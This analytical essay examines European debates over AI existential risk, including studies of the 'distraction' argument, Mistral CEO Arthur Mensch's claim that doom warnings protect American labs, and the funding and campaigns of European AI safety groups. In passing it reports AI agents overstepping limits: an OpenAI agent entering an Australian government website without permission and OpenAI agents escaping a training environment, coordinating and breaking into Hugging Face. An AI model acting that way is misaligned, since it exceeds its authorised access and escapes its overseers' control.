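Both AlgorithmWatch texts assume that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) say so outright in *AI going rogue?*. The researchers, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, reviewed the academic literature on AI and existential risk. They searched two large databases of peer-reviewed work in September 2024 and got 233 results. They removed duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject, and at least two of the researchers read each of the remaining 81.

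Bareis and colleagues criticise papers on uncontrollable AI because almost none discuss what such an AI would need in order to exist, such as chips, investment and data centres. The papers also define AGI badly, and many calculate probabilities for events that have never happened. Bareis and colleagues call such futures "wishful worries", David Brock's phrase for problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones. They argue that the public and politicians have limited attention, and that resources devoted to one possible future "inevitably" come from another future or from a present problem.

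The review by Bareis and colleagues doesn't justify the word "inevitably", because it covers how researchers argue and didn't measure what officials or voters neglected. Attention to AI as a whole also grew enormously in 2023, so extinction and discrimination could both have gained attention at the expense of some unrelated subject. Even many weak papers don't show that the risk is small. Bareis and colleagues also acknowledge that their databases leave out part of the field, which is a real limitation because, as they note, blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate.

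### Testing the argument on the public

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

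Hoes and Gilardi randomly split the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read five about AI's immediate dangers, the third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or politics wouldn't affect the answers. In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how great the impact would be. In the third, they rated all three.

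The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The last column gives the probability of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want this probability below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
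| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Most ratings for immediate harm also rose slightly, though usually by too little to rule out chance, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

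The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. On its own, it would be decent evidence for the critics. But the fall did not reappear in the third study, which had more participants, each of whom answered questions about every outcome rather than one of each kind. The published figures for the third study imply a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one looks unlikely, at least among Americans. Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of distraction, a more careful claim than the one in their title.

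The experiments have other limits. Nobody from an EU country took part, and reading five headlines once is very different from two years of alarming news. The argument depends on attention being limited, which the ratings don't capture because a person can give every danger a ten. Comparing readers with people who read nothing also misses the possibility that a newspaper may run a front page about extinction instead of one about the Dutch parents. The results are evidence against the idea that frightening stories make people care less about discrimination, but the experiments didn't test whether those stories keep people from hearing about it.

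Some people who want the public to take AI's dangers seriously now doubt that warning of extinction is a good way to get attention. According to *From catastrophic to concrete*, messages about existential risk have not mobilised the public for long, while concern about AI rises when people hear about nearer harms such as losing their jobs. If that's right, critics may overestimate how much public attention the warnings capture.

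### Lawmakers' time and money

The distraction argument depends less on public concern than on what parliaments, regulators and funders do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to assess whether extinction warnings distract them. Seven philosophers and social scientists wrote it, most of them in Belgium and most at universities, including KU Leuven and Utrecht. At least one of the seven has a stake in the answer, because Risto Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter calling for a pause.

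They break the argument into four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction. It is supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, let companies steer discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would detract from work on present harms.

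Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of these claims. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than extinction warnings. Executives have dominated policy debates in other industries too, including tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. Companies also continue to respond to present problems when their reputation suffers. For example, Google took Gemini's image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. They add that stirring up fear of AI would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened politicians may well regulate sooner.

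Their main example of whether extinction warnings divert lawmakers from present harms is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills in 2024 on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", but concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, removing bias from a model's training data may do nothing to stop a more advanced model from escaping control, so people have to choose which problem to work on.

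California supports the distraction argument less than its proponents suggest. Legislators did spend months on a bill that protected nobody because Newsom vetoed it, but they passed the other bills in the same session, which is hard to explain if extinction warnings had left no room for anything else. A bigger weakness is that nearly all the evidence about legislation is American, while Europe's digital-rights groups are mainly worried about EU law.

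There is little European evidence on either side. Bareis and colleagues mention von der Leyen's 2023 speech and Yoshua Bengio's appointment in 2024 to chair one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These examples show that people worried about extinction gained access to the Commission, but not that anyone working on discrimination lost access.

The funding figures are just as hard to interpret. Loi and colleagues complain that Open Philanthropy, an American funder with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. But digital-rights groups have lost that money only if they would otherwise have received it, which seems doubtful. In November 2023, when extinction warnings were prominent in the news, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, though they set no timetable. Redress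 for the Dutch parents is likely to cost €12 billion, more than thirty times Open Philanthropy's figure. A critic might say that this is the problem, since spending a small part of that sum earlier on supervision could have prevented much of the harm.

### What the surveys can't see

The critics' best reply is that distraction happens inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's findings count against the simple version of the argument, in which frightening stories change individual minds. But it notes that the findings do not settle who sets the agenda, which experts officials listen to, what gets funding or what regulators work on. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap"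 around already documented harms. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) likewise treats shared stories about AI's future as shaping government funding and regulation.

This version of the argument doesn't require a change in public opinion, because a few well-placed people may be enough. Loi and colleagues give an American example. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. No survey would detect that kind of influence, but the example doesn't show that Heinrich neglected anything because of it.

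The institutional version is also much harder to test, since investigations that regulators never opened leave no record. Researchers could compare how European regulators divided their staff and inspections before and after 2023, or look for planned laws on discrimination that governments dropped in favour of work on loss of control. None of these writers has done so. The claim is plausible, since fashionable subjects do sometimes take over organisations, but the only evidence so far is examples of access and influence.

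Even clear evidence that extinction warnings had displaced attention to present harms wouldn't prove that the change was a mistake. Calling something a distraction assumes that it matters less. If AI has almost no chance of causing extinction, a minister who spends time on it is taking that time from people like the Dutch parents, but if the chance is several per cent, the minister may be right to do so. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, want the two camps to evaluate particular risks separately from the politics of risk, and the distraction argument is about the politics. A critic who wants extinction off the agenda altogether also has to show that it is very unlikely, which can't be done with evidence about biased benefit checks.

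## The case that talk of doom protects American companies

AlgorithmWatch accuses American AI companies of using extinction warnings to escape regulation, while Arthur Mensch, who runs the Paris company Mistral AI, says they use the warnings to get regulation that protects them. In June 2026 he called their message "marketing of fear" and said it would "solidify monopolies", according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). In his view, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation simply to stop competitors from catching up.

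Both accusations could be right if they concern different rules. A company might resist liability for what its products do today but welcome a licensing requirement for future models that few rivals could meet. Among the accusers, though, Mensch and other executives want lighter rules for AI, while digital-rights groups want stricter ones.

### How rules could protect the leaders

Mensch argues that warnings of catastrophe give governments a reason to require expensive tests and to restrict models that anyone can download. The large American labs can pay for the tests, and they mostly sell access to models that can't be downloaded. European challengers have less money and rely more on open release. Whether or not the rules made anyone safer, they would leave the leaders with less competition.

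The point about cost is ordinary economics. If a law required €20 million of testing for every new model, a large company and a start-up would pay the same amount, but the large company could spread it over far more customers. According to The Next Web, Anthropic was worth about $965 billion in June 2026 and Mistral about €11.7 billion, a ratio of roughly seventy to one.

Restrictions on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and adapt, could do more damage. A developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back or see what people do with them, so a duty to monitor or recall models could amount to a ban on publishing weights. Mistral uses open release to compete with richer companies (Goldman, *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, 2025). On 29 October 2026 it published the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion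 parameters (Lausson, *Mistral Large 4 est disponible en poids ouverts*, 2026).

But whether safety rules protect the leaders depends on how governments write them. If a rule covers only the most capable models, the American labs have to comply first and smaller companies may escape it altogether. A slowdown at the frontier would help the leaders only if it also held back their rivals, who could otherwise catch up.

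The argument is contradicted by an episode in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for users outside the United States after a US government directive that cited national security. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) treats this as a warning about Europe's dependence on American technology. Mistral's new marketing chief, Brian Hall, thanked Anthropic and the US government for showing why Mistral was "in such an interesting position". The directive wasn't about extinction, but it showed that limits on supposedly dangerous models can drive customers away from an American lab and help its European rival.

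### Mensch's arguments

Mensch has given several reasons for dismissing the warnings, some better than others. In 2023, critics objected that Mistral's first model gave detailed instructions for making a bomb, which competing models refused to do. "It was not a mistake," Mensch told Sifted. He compared Mistral's models to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as useful software. On this view a model is a tool, and much of the responsibility for its use lies with the people who build products with it.

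In April 2024 Mensch told the *New York Times* that talk of AGI was "about creating God", and added, "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI" (quoted in Hogg (2024), *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs' obsession with AI*). Whether a machine can match people at intellectual work has nothing to do with whether God exists, though his remarks may be fair as mockery of the fervour around AGI. Mensch did expect AI to change jobs so quickly that workers would have to retrain within about two years.

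Mensch again attacked warnings about extreme AI risks around the AI summit in India in February 2026, where Sam Altman suggested an international AI body modelled on the nuclear watchdog. He called such warnings mostly "distraction tactics" and considered mass influence over what people think a more real danger, according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*.

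Mensch made his best argument in September, after a month in which an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission and OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model that failed its safety standards. He told CNBC that the American debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", as Constantin (2026) reports in *'A cover for the negligence'*. Even people who think AI is dangerous can accept this argument. When a company's agent breaks into a website, it is reasonable to ask first why the company failed to contain it, and then what a superintelligence might do.

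Yet Mensch, like Nuria Oliver, comes close to sharing a worry of AI safety advocates. He said that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and that companies need systems to contain them. Even if past failures were due to negligence, that doesn't show that the same systems could contain a much more capable agent.

### LeCun and the French commission

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, doubts the warnings on more technical grounds. He argues that language models learn mainly from text, understand little of the physical world and plan badly, so human-level AI will need a different design. In October 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the *Financial Times* that leading AI companies wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". Regulatory capture occurs when an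 industry shapes rules for its own benefit. LeCun feared that a few companies would control AI if the warnings succeeded.

LeCun's technical argument is relevant to the forecasts, unlike Mensch's atheism, because it is about what AI can do. If he is right, companies that rely on language models will take longer to reach AGI than they expect. But LeCun is trying to build a different design, which might be dangerous too. He also had a stake in both arguments. Meta gave away the weights of its main models while he worked there, and the company he has since started in Paris benefits if investors think language models are a dead end.

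The AI commission that the French government set up in September 2023 included Mensch, LeCun and Cédric O, a former digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it. In its March 2024 report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, the commission warned against excessive pessimism and excessive optimism, and expected neither mass unemployment nor automatic economic growth. It was much more concerned that France would fall behind, and recommended spending about €5 billion a year on AI for five years.

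Mistral stood to gain from that money, but the report was more than company lobbying. The commission had other members with no stake in Mistral, including a trade unionist, and it also proposed a world organisation for AI. One of the commission's two chairs, Anne Bouverot, later prepared the Paris summit of February 2025 as President Macron's envoy.

### Mainly a cybersecurity problem

By September 2026 it was harder to say that the danger was imaginary. Politico's *Don't believe the doomers*, published on 24 September, presented the views of European company leaders and security experts who saw mainly a cybersecurity problem. That is a narrower claim than saying there is nothing to fear, and it suggests that defenders should keep looking for flaws, repairing software and controlling access, but much faster.

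Mensch had described the danger in similar terms to a French parliamentary inquiry in May, saying that modern models could find vulnerabilities, suggest ways to exploit them and orchestrate attacks. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*, he also said that Mistral's own models or Chinese ones could find the vulnerabilities associated with Anthropic's Mythos. He opposed letting Mythos scan the French army's code, because he thought the resulting dependence would be almost impossible to reverse.

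If Mensch is right about what these models can do, keeping Mythos away from customers would give little protection, which helps his case against restrictions. But attackers could then also download similarly capable models from companies like his own and remove their safeguards. A government that accepted his description of the danger might reasonably want models tested before they are openly released.

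Cybersecurity and loss of control also overlap. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had reached the public internet during a training exercise, coordinated with one another and broken into Hugging Face, a large library of AI models. The break-in was a security failure that better barriers might have prevented, but it was a failure of control too, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out.

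### Sincere people with something to gain

In *Will superintelligence kill us?*, an EUalive analysis of 14 September 2026, Georgi Gotev describes the break-in. He argues that the labs may sincerely fear their technology and still use that fear against cheaper competitors. People can believe a product is dangerous and release it anyway, because otherwise a competitor will release it first.

Gotev starts by comparing estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. A panel of 194 experts considered a less extreme catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and typically put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Hubinger's figure is at least five times the panel's 2050 estimate, even though it is for a worse outcome over a shorter period. LeCun and some other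 researchers put the chance of extinction this decade close to zero. Gotev concludes that people who train the most powerful models are more frightened than the wider field.

Commercial interest doesn't explain that gap very well, since a company can sell software without its staff predicting human extinction. People inside the labs may know more, or the labs may attract people who were already worried. Still, Gotev lists several ways the warnings help the companies. They make a rival's next launch politically harder, support limits on exports of advanced chips, and make paid access to a closed model look like a public service.

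The commercial motive is clearest in the fight over Chinese open-weight models. On 8 September, American agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies of extracting know-how from American models "at an industrial scale" through distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI and Anthropic have urged Washington to respond with sanctions, trade blacklists, and bans from government devices and American cloud services. These measures would hurt companies that undercut OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices.

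Such requests are better evidence of protectionism than general warnings, because OpenAI and Anthropic would give up almost nothing if Washington agreed, whereas a binding slowdown would restrict their own work too. But a request that serves a company can still be justified, and the accusations of copying may well be true.

European companies might not lose from these measures. Chinese developers compete with Mistral as well as with the American labs, so a ban aimed only at them could bring Mistral customers. A ban on all open-weight models would be a greater risk to Mistral. The EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre have begun testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones, according to Stanciuc's *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (2026). With their own results, officials would not have to rely on Mensch's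 or Altman's claims about how dangerous such models are.

### What Mistral and its allies gain

If a financial interest is a reason to discount what Altman says about AGI, it is also a reason to discount what Mensch says about the warnings. Mistral gains in several ways if European officials believe him:

- Lighter rules would lower its costs and protect its freedom to publish models.
- Fear of dependence on America gives governments and companies a reason to buy from Mistral, whose customers include the French state and army.
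- If the main problem is badly contained agents, Mistral can offer the monitoring systems it already supplies to its customers.

Mensch also makes forecasts that help his company. In May he told the French inquiry that the next 24 months would decide whether Europe kept a meaningful share of the value AI creates, according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* (2026). In October, soon after Mistral announced a €3 billion fundraising, he said the company was only a few months from catching up with the American giants and claimed a "technological leap" for Large 4, as Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reports. In June he had conceded that Mistral did not yet have the best language models. His forecast may come true, but the scientists who wrote to von der Leyen told her not to rely on chief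 executives' predictions about their own products.

Other European companies have interests too. In May 2026 the heads of Mistral, the software company SAP, the chip-equipment maker ASML and four other large firms called for reduced and simpler AI rules, according to Reuters' *Top European tech CEOs call for easier AI rules* (2026) and The Stack. ASML sells the machines that make advanced chips, so it profits when companies build more AI. It also invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025 and is a major shareholder. By contrast, the "Europe tech leaders" who backed a slowdown in Forsdick's *'Our industry sees the risks and is concerned'* (2026) included executives of Anthropic and Microsoft, so their opinions seem more closely linked to their employer than to the continent they work on.

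None of this makes Mensch wrong. Europeans could want their own AI industry without accepting his account of the warnings. A Semafor writer who worked on a study of Europe's AI prospects was alarmed by the continent's economic dependence and noted that Mistral was the only European firm near the frontier. But he rejected the idea that the warnings were marketing, because the fears are older than the products, as O'Sullivan's history also shows.

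### Where digital-rights groups disagree

Digital-rights groups and their academic allies agree with Mensch that American companies benefit from exaggerated talk about AI and that Europe depends too heavily on those companies. In Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), the economist Cecilia Rikap criticizes rhetoric that presents AI as "either wonderful or horrible" but always extremely powerful. She thinks this rhetoric keeps people from asking who develops the technology and for what purpose.

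Rikap writes mainly about the power of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out much of the computing that other businesses depend on. A European model that runs on their machines doesn't remove that dependence. Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, while Mensch was presenting his company as the European champion that would make competition fairer.

The AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024) goes further and questions competitiveness and sovereignty as goals. It calls on Europe to challenge concentrated power in the technology industry and argues that large investments in "a predefined innovation trajectory" won't serve the public. Mensch also opposes concentration, but his remedy is more competition, with Mistral among the winners. A European supplier won't reassure people who object to what AI is used for. Mensch wants Europe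 to have its own military AI, and in May 2026 he rejected Pope Leo's criticism of such uses, according to RTÉ's *Mistral CEO rejects Pope Leo's AI criticism*.

This disagreement affected the last weeks of negotiations on the AI Act in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy were pressing for lighter rules on the models behind products like ChatGPT. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) asked lawmakers to regulate these models lightly because many of the new companies building them were European. It noted that barely 3% of the world's AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion came from the EU. A digital-rights group argued that this was no reason to exempt anyone, since a biased model can do the same harm whether its maker is large or small.

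## How AI safety advocates in Europe answer

AI safety advocates were lobbying in those same weeks. On 23 November 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI rules, discussed the AI Act with the staff of Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market. A week later it spoke to the staff of Věra Jourová, a Commission vice-president, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), which uses the EU's lobbying register. Such advocates agree with digital-rights groups that the makers of powerful models need binding rules, but they worry most about models more capable than today's.

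The European side of the movement includes seven organisations that do rather different work:

- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the American non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, lobbies in Brussels and runs a website that tracks the AI Act.
- The Future Society gave a Boston address for both its head office and its EU office in 2024.
- The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), in Paris, trains researchers, develops tests of AI safeguards and briefs officials.
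- SaferAI, which the Frenchman Siméon Campos founded, rates how well AI companies manage risk and works on technical standards.
- The AI Safety Lab at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, does academic research.
- PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands, organises volunteers and protests in favour of a pause in the development of the most capable models.
- The Existential Risk Observatory, also Dutch, tries to make the public aware of the risk of extinction.

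These advocates form a small circle. Campos co-founded EffiSciences, the French group that set up CeSIA in May 2024. PauseAI's *Legal Information* lists Otto Barten, who founded the Existential Risk Observatory, as secretary of PauseAI's board.

### Who pays them

Critics say the AI safety movement in Europe depends on American money. This is truer of the organisations that distribute the money than of the original donors.

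FLI is by far the richest of the seven. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. Its largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, who grew up in Canada and co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer on its board, has also donated. Elon Musk paid for FLI's first research grants, but the institute now refuses donations from big technology firms and any AI company, including Musk's own and Anthropic.

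Official registers can be misleading without other sources. FLI's entry in the German parliament's register, Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), shows about €38.5 million in donations for 2025, nearly all of it from the Lightcone Foundation and less than €40,000 from other donors. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile in a database of grant-makers, lists a $162.6 million grant with which FLI itself established the Lightcone Foundation that same year. FLI therefore seems mostly to have received its own money back. It also reported spending nothing on lobbying in Germany, although it named three people who lobby there.

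The Future Society had a budget of just under €2 million in 2023. Its biggest donor, DALHAP Investments, gave €750,000. Three American donors, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, FLI and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, together gave €897,000, or 45% of the budget. FLI alone gave 18%, so when it and The Future Society support the same proposal, their endorsements are not fully independent.

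The other groups are much poorer. CeSIA planned to spend about $338,000 in its first year and had raised $150,000 when it appealed for more. According to the crowdfunding site Manifund, SaferAI was looking for another $300,000, partly to pay a salary to Campos, who had been living on other grants. PauseAI UK had raised about £13,000 in two months and could cover only three more months of minimal spending.

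None of these disclosures shows an AI company paying for the movement. They can't rule out donors who have a stake in an AI company, since FLI's ban covers companies but not their shareholders. Buterin, at least, doesn't seem to control what his money pays for. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reports that he disagrees with FLI's current political stance and fears that big political campaigns for AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a backlash.

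### Does it matter who gives the warning?

People who take the risk seriously often reply that a danger is just as real when the person warning about it has something to sell. The British science writer Tom Chivers made this case in Semafor. He compares today's AI developers with the physicists of a century ago who thought that splitting the atom could lead to a devastating weapon. Other physicists dismissed the idea as "moonshine", and it would have been a mistake to trust those skeptics blindly. Chivers says he doesn't know who is right about AI.

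The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss a warning just because it sounds like science fiction. But he picked a case in which the worried experts were right, and many other expert warnings have not come true. The physicists also weren't raising money for a company that would build the bomb. The example therefore supports investigating the claim, which most critics of the labs also want officials to do.

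Some people on the advocates' side concede much of the critics' case. *AGI Hype*, a post on a forum where many AI safety researchers write, calls such hype a marketing strategy, a fundraising tool and "a policy red herring". It considers four possible futures, in which AGI does or doesn't arrive and governments regulate either AGI or today's AI. If AGI arrives, nobody can say how the industry will fare under either set of rules. If it never arrives, rules aimed at today's AI will restrict the companies, while rules aimed at AGI will leave their actual products lightly regulated. The post concludes that a company that doesn't know whether AGI will arrive should want lawmakers to concentrate on AGI.

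This argument oversimplifies the politics. It assumes that rules written with AGI in mind cost companies nothing until AGI exists, but requiring them to let outsiders test every leading model before release would take money and time now. It also assumes that lawmakers who work on AGI will neglect everything else, and there is little evidence of that so far.

One reader replied that the incentive to exaggerate didn't change their prediction that AGI was imminent. Another called it a serious mistake to choose policies for a world without AGI merely because the hype benefits Sam Altman. The post's author largely agreed, but objected to starting from Altman's word instead of reviewing research from across the field and dividing effort between short-term and long-term risks accordingly. The author accepted that such a review might show AGI to be "extremely likely". The remaining disagreement was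 mainly about the evidence for AGI rather than motives.

### Talking like a regulator

Many advocates avoid the quarrel over AGI by using terms already in the law. In its July 2026 newsletter, *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts"), CeSIA argues for stricter supervision of AI without mentioning AGI. It starts with the EU's safety standard for large aircraft, under which any single failure that could destroy the plane must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The EU's aviation safety agency checks the manufacturer's work, and the agency's own pilots take part in the test flights. Under the AI Act, by contrast, companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their models, and they do this themselves, against limits they also set. CeSIA adds that even a pressure cooker or a bag of cement needs a third-party certificate before it can be sold in Europe.

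The comparison with aviation is a convincing argument for using independent evaluators, but it is less helpful about how they should check AI. Engineers can use decades of flights to estimate how often a part fails. Nobody has a similar record for models that escape human control, so evaluators of AI would have to rely far more on judgement. CeSIA also blames the lack of outside evaluation for the AI incidents that it says now happen daily, but doesn't show that outside evaluators would have prevented them.

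In its 2025 entry in the German parliament's lobby register, FLI also called for the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI to require testing by qualified, independent third parties. If CeSIA is right that Europe still had no mandatory independent evaluation a year later, FLI and its allies had lost on the point they cared about most. They did better on enforcement. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to have models evaluated, order changes and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. On 9 July, CeSIA and six other European organisations had urged Ursula von der Leyen in a letter to apply the rules diligently. They were joined by Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the two members who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act.

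SaferAI does less visible work on technical standards. Campos is a technical expert at ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, the international and European standards bodies, according to *Siméon Campos*, his profile on the OECD's AI website. A law may require only that a company manage risk, while a standard can specify what the company has to do. SaferAI also publishes ratings of the companies, which have the advantage of requiring no new law.

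Using regulators' language probably does more to win over critics than arguing about timelines. The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen in November 2025 wanted impartial evidence instead of company claims, and Senén Barro complained that secrecy kept academics from knowing what the labs were doing. Independent evaluation would help with both problems, and officials can support it without deciding whether AGI is coming.

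The drawback is that officials can accept the tests and forget the concerns behind them. PauseAI UK refuses to take that risk. It acknowledges "large short-term incentives" to soften its demands, but thinks softening them would draw attention away from the most severe risks. It is glad that its name makes its main demand hard to disguise.

### Red lines

CeSIA and The Future Society had their greatest public success with the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which they organised with a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, and to enforce it. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA, said that if countries couldn't agree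 on what they wanted from AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do", The Verge Today reported.

The Call doesn't mention AGI, but it warns that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities". The dangers it lists include engineered pandemics, manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations. Global Call for AI Red Lines' press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), also mentions recent cases of delusion and suicide linked to AI. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed at the launch. Many had no AI product to sell, including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons.

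Signatures like these make it harder to call the warnings a sales pitch, although staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too. The signatures don't show how large the danger is, because neither a chief executive's commercial interest nor a Nobel Prize in economics determines whether a warning is true. Üzümcü's signature is perhaps the most useful, because he knows from experience how countries check that others are keeping to a ban.

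CeSIA helped draft red lines for a model treaty that FLI published in 2026. They cover autonomous cyberweapons, AI help with weapons of mass destruction, and AI that evades human control. Compliance would be hard to check. A government can forbid a company to sell a tool for making nerve gas, but no company sets out to build a model that evades its operators, so a ban on such models would work only if someone could reliably test for that behavior before release.

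The campaign has influenced political discussion more than political action. The IPU, the international organisation of national parliaments, took up the Call at an event on parliaments' role in setting limits for AI. In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, there was no sign of a binding agreement between governments.

### Allies and marches

CeSIA said in its first fundraising appeal that AI ethics and AI safety were "somewhat divided", and that it saw the same split starting in France. It feared making this worse, so it invited people from both fields to its round tables. The two fields do share some opponents. When the Commission proposed to loosen the rules on AI, CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* ("Who gains from simplifying the rules?") objected, as a digital-rights group might have, that companies would judge their own case and could exempt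 their own systems.

PauseAI has tried to build the same alliance through protest. In February 2026, PauseAI UK and groups concerned with present harms led about 300 people through London to Google DeepMind's offices, in what PauseAI UK calls the largest AI protest in the world. PauseAI UK also persuaded more than 60 British politicians to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, who runs the company.

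On 23 February PauseAI held a conference inside the European Parliament and then demonstrated outside it, calling on the EU to open talks on a global treaty to pause frontier AI. At the conference Benifei said that loss of control was a real threat. Saskia Bricmont, another member of the Parliament, saw political momentum "towards a moratorium on AI development", according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. These remarks committed no one to act. The Commission backed a slowdown seven months later, but that doesn't show that PauseAI influenced the decision.

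Far more people seem to share the movement's caution than attend its marches. In an OpinionWay survey for CeSIA, 42% of French people wanted to slow AI sharply or pause it temporarily, and only 8% wanted to speed it up in France and Europe. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* also reports that 62% wanted AI to put safety, rights and ethics first, against 21% who preferred performance and innovation. These figures are better evidence of support for stricter rules than of fear of extinction, because someone who expects to lose a job to AI, or simply dislikes it, may also want it to slow down. The question behind the 62% figure grouped safety with rights, so the result doesn't show which of the two respondents had in mind.

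### Europe 2031

Other Europeans also expect very powerful AI soon, but they mainly fear that Europe will have too little of it. On 11 June 2026 eight of them published Europe 2031, a story of about 18,000 words on how the continent could decline. The authors are Stan van Baarsen, Michiel Bakker, Chivers, Judith Dada, Philip Fox, Daan Juijn, Alex Petropoulos and Lily Stelling. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* describes them as AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors. They call their work "disciplined imagination, not a prediction" on the Europe 2031 website (2026).

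Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) describes scepticism about hype as one cause of Europe's decline. It says that when GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, European sceptics took this as proof of an AI bubble and momentum stalled, while American labs had already begun using their own models to build the next ones. It also says that most European civil servants are barred from using the best systems on data-protection grounds, so the people writing the rules often don't understand what they are regulating.

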